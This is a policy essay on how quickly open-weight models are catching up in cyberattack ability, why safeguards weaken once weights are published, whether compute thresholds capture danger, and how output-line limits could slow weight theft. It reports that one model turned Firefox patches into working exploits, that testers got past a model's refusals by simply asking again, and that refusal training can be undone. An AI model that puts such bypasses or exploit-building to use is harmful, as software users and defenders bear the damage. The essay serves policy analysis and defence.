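Open models have become good at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released less than seven months before it. In 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

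The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results probably overstate what the model could do against a well-protected target. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that GLM-5.2 was well behind the strongest closed American models. AISI says its figures are not a forecast of how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large gains in April 2026.

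GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, has already produced working cyberweapons. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes a test in which the model was given security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A patch makes one exploit useless, but the model's owner can use the model to exploit the next flaw.

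Inspecting a hacking model also carries a different risk from inspecting an exploit. An inspector who reads an exploit can make it useless to the host, but if an inspector copies a hacking model, both the inspector and the host can use it.

Moonshot tried to limit the danger of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights in early November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

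The cut lowers the model's success rate, but only slightly. If each attempt were independent, a model with an 81% success rate would succeed at least once in two tries 96% of the time, which is more often than the uncut model succeeded in one try. The true figure is probably lower, because the model may now fail some tasks however often it tries. But its new owners can also train it further, and nothing prevents them from putting attack material back in.

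Other safeguards are weaker still once the weights are public. According to AISI, a company can monitor users, block requests and ban accounts only while it controls access to the model, and people with the weights can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task in AISI's tests, the testers simply asked again.

Publication does make a model's hacking ability easier to verify. As Maier pointed out in October, nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's figures while it kept the weights to itself. Now any government can download the model and measure how well it hacks, but no government can find out who else has downloaded it or what they are doing with it. A treaty could limit the hacking ability of the models that companies publish, and inspectors could enforce that limit by testing them. They could not enforce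 a rule against possessing or using such a model any better than a rule against possessing malware.

The White House's voluntary framework currently reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Whether dangerous uses need large models

All of this assumes that the models worth worrying about are large when trained. Gupta and Reddie (2026) think that assumption has distorted American security policy. The "mirage" in their title, *The LLM Mirage*, is the belief that the danger from AI grows with the compute used to train large language models. They argue that governments like this belief because chips are easy to count, but a chip count can be a poor guide to harm.

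As evidence, they note that Chinese companies have trained leading models such as DeepSeek-R1 on chips that complied with US export rules, and that some military systems need hardly any compute. Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. These run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200 data center chip, so a thousand drones would carry about as much computing power as 70 H200s. A Chinese-origin dataset called Zhousidun was built for a similar purpose, to train a program that picks out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

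Gupta and Reddie are right about targeting. A model small enough to run on a drone would fall below any compute threshold that a treaty could enforce, and satellites would not find the computer that trained it. Limits on weapons that use such models would be about as hard to verify as cyber limits.

Their case is weaker for hacking. They list it among the uses that escape compute controls, but both of their examples of small military systems involve targeting. AISI has tracked hacking ability since 2023 and finds that the most capable models have consistently been closed frontier models. Compute still seems to determine who gets a new hacking ability first, though others catch up within months.

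Gupta and Reddie want governments to define a weapon by what it can do and what its owner intends. Independent evaluators would test models on specific dangerous tasks, such as finding unknown software flaws or recognizing targets in poor visibility, and regulators would adjust compute thresholds to match the results. This would measure the danger much better than counting FLOP.

It would also be much harder to verify between rivals. The proposal is for a domestic American system in which companies hand over their models, data or chips for testing at a secure government facility. Neither China nor the United States would send its targeting software to the other for testing. Even if a sealed computing room protected the secrets, inspectors could test only the models that a state chose to bring.

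### What still limits a copied model

Copies lose some of their value as better models appear. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. A lag of 4 to 7 months may be enough for a browser, whose maker can update it automatically, but hospitals and power companies often take longer to replace old software.

A successful treaty would weaken this protection. If a cap on training slowed progress at the frontier, a model that someone stole or trained in secret would stay close to the best available for years. A banned copy would therefore be more valuable if the cap held everyone else back effectively.

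Hardware still limits how widely a state can use its copy of a model. Running a million agents requires a site that satellites can find, although running a small team of them does not. Epoch AI likewise notes that companies with less compute find it harder to serve many users.

The remaining defense is to keep the weights from leaving the site where the developer trains or runs them, and a physical limit on the site's outgoing data line can help. Suppose the site runs 10,000 agents that together write 500,000 tokens a second. At about 4 bytes a token, they produce 2 megabytes a second. If the line could carry no more than that, a thief who took over the whole line would need nearly six days to send out a terabyte of weights, and one who used a tenth of it to avoid notice would need about two months. Inspectors could check the line's capacity without seeing any of the data, though guards would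 also have to stop people from carrying out drives.

The same line would not stop distillation, because the answers leave through the channel meant for customers. Four billion tokens are about 16 gigabytes, or a little over two hours of the site's normal output. Developers can offer their best models only to selected customers in response, which Epoch AI expects would make it harder for others to keep up.

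Both measures work only if the owner wants to keep the model in. They can help a government stop a foreign spy or a criminal group, but a government that is itself breaking the treaty can order a second line or send an official to carry the model out on a drive.
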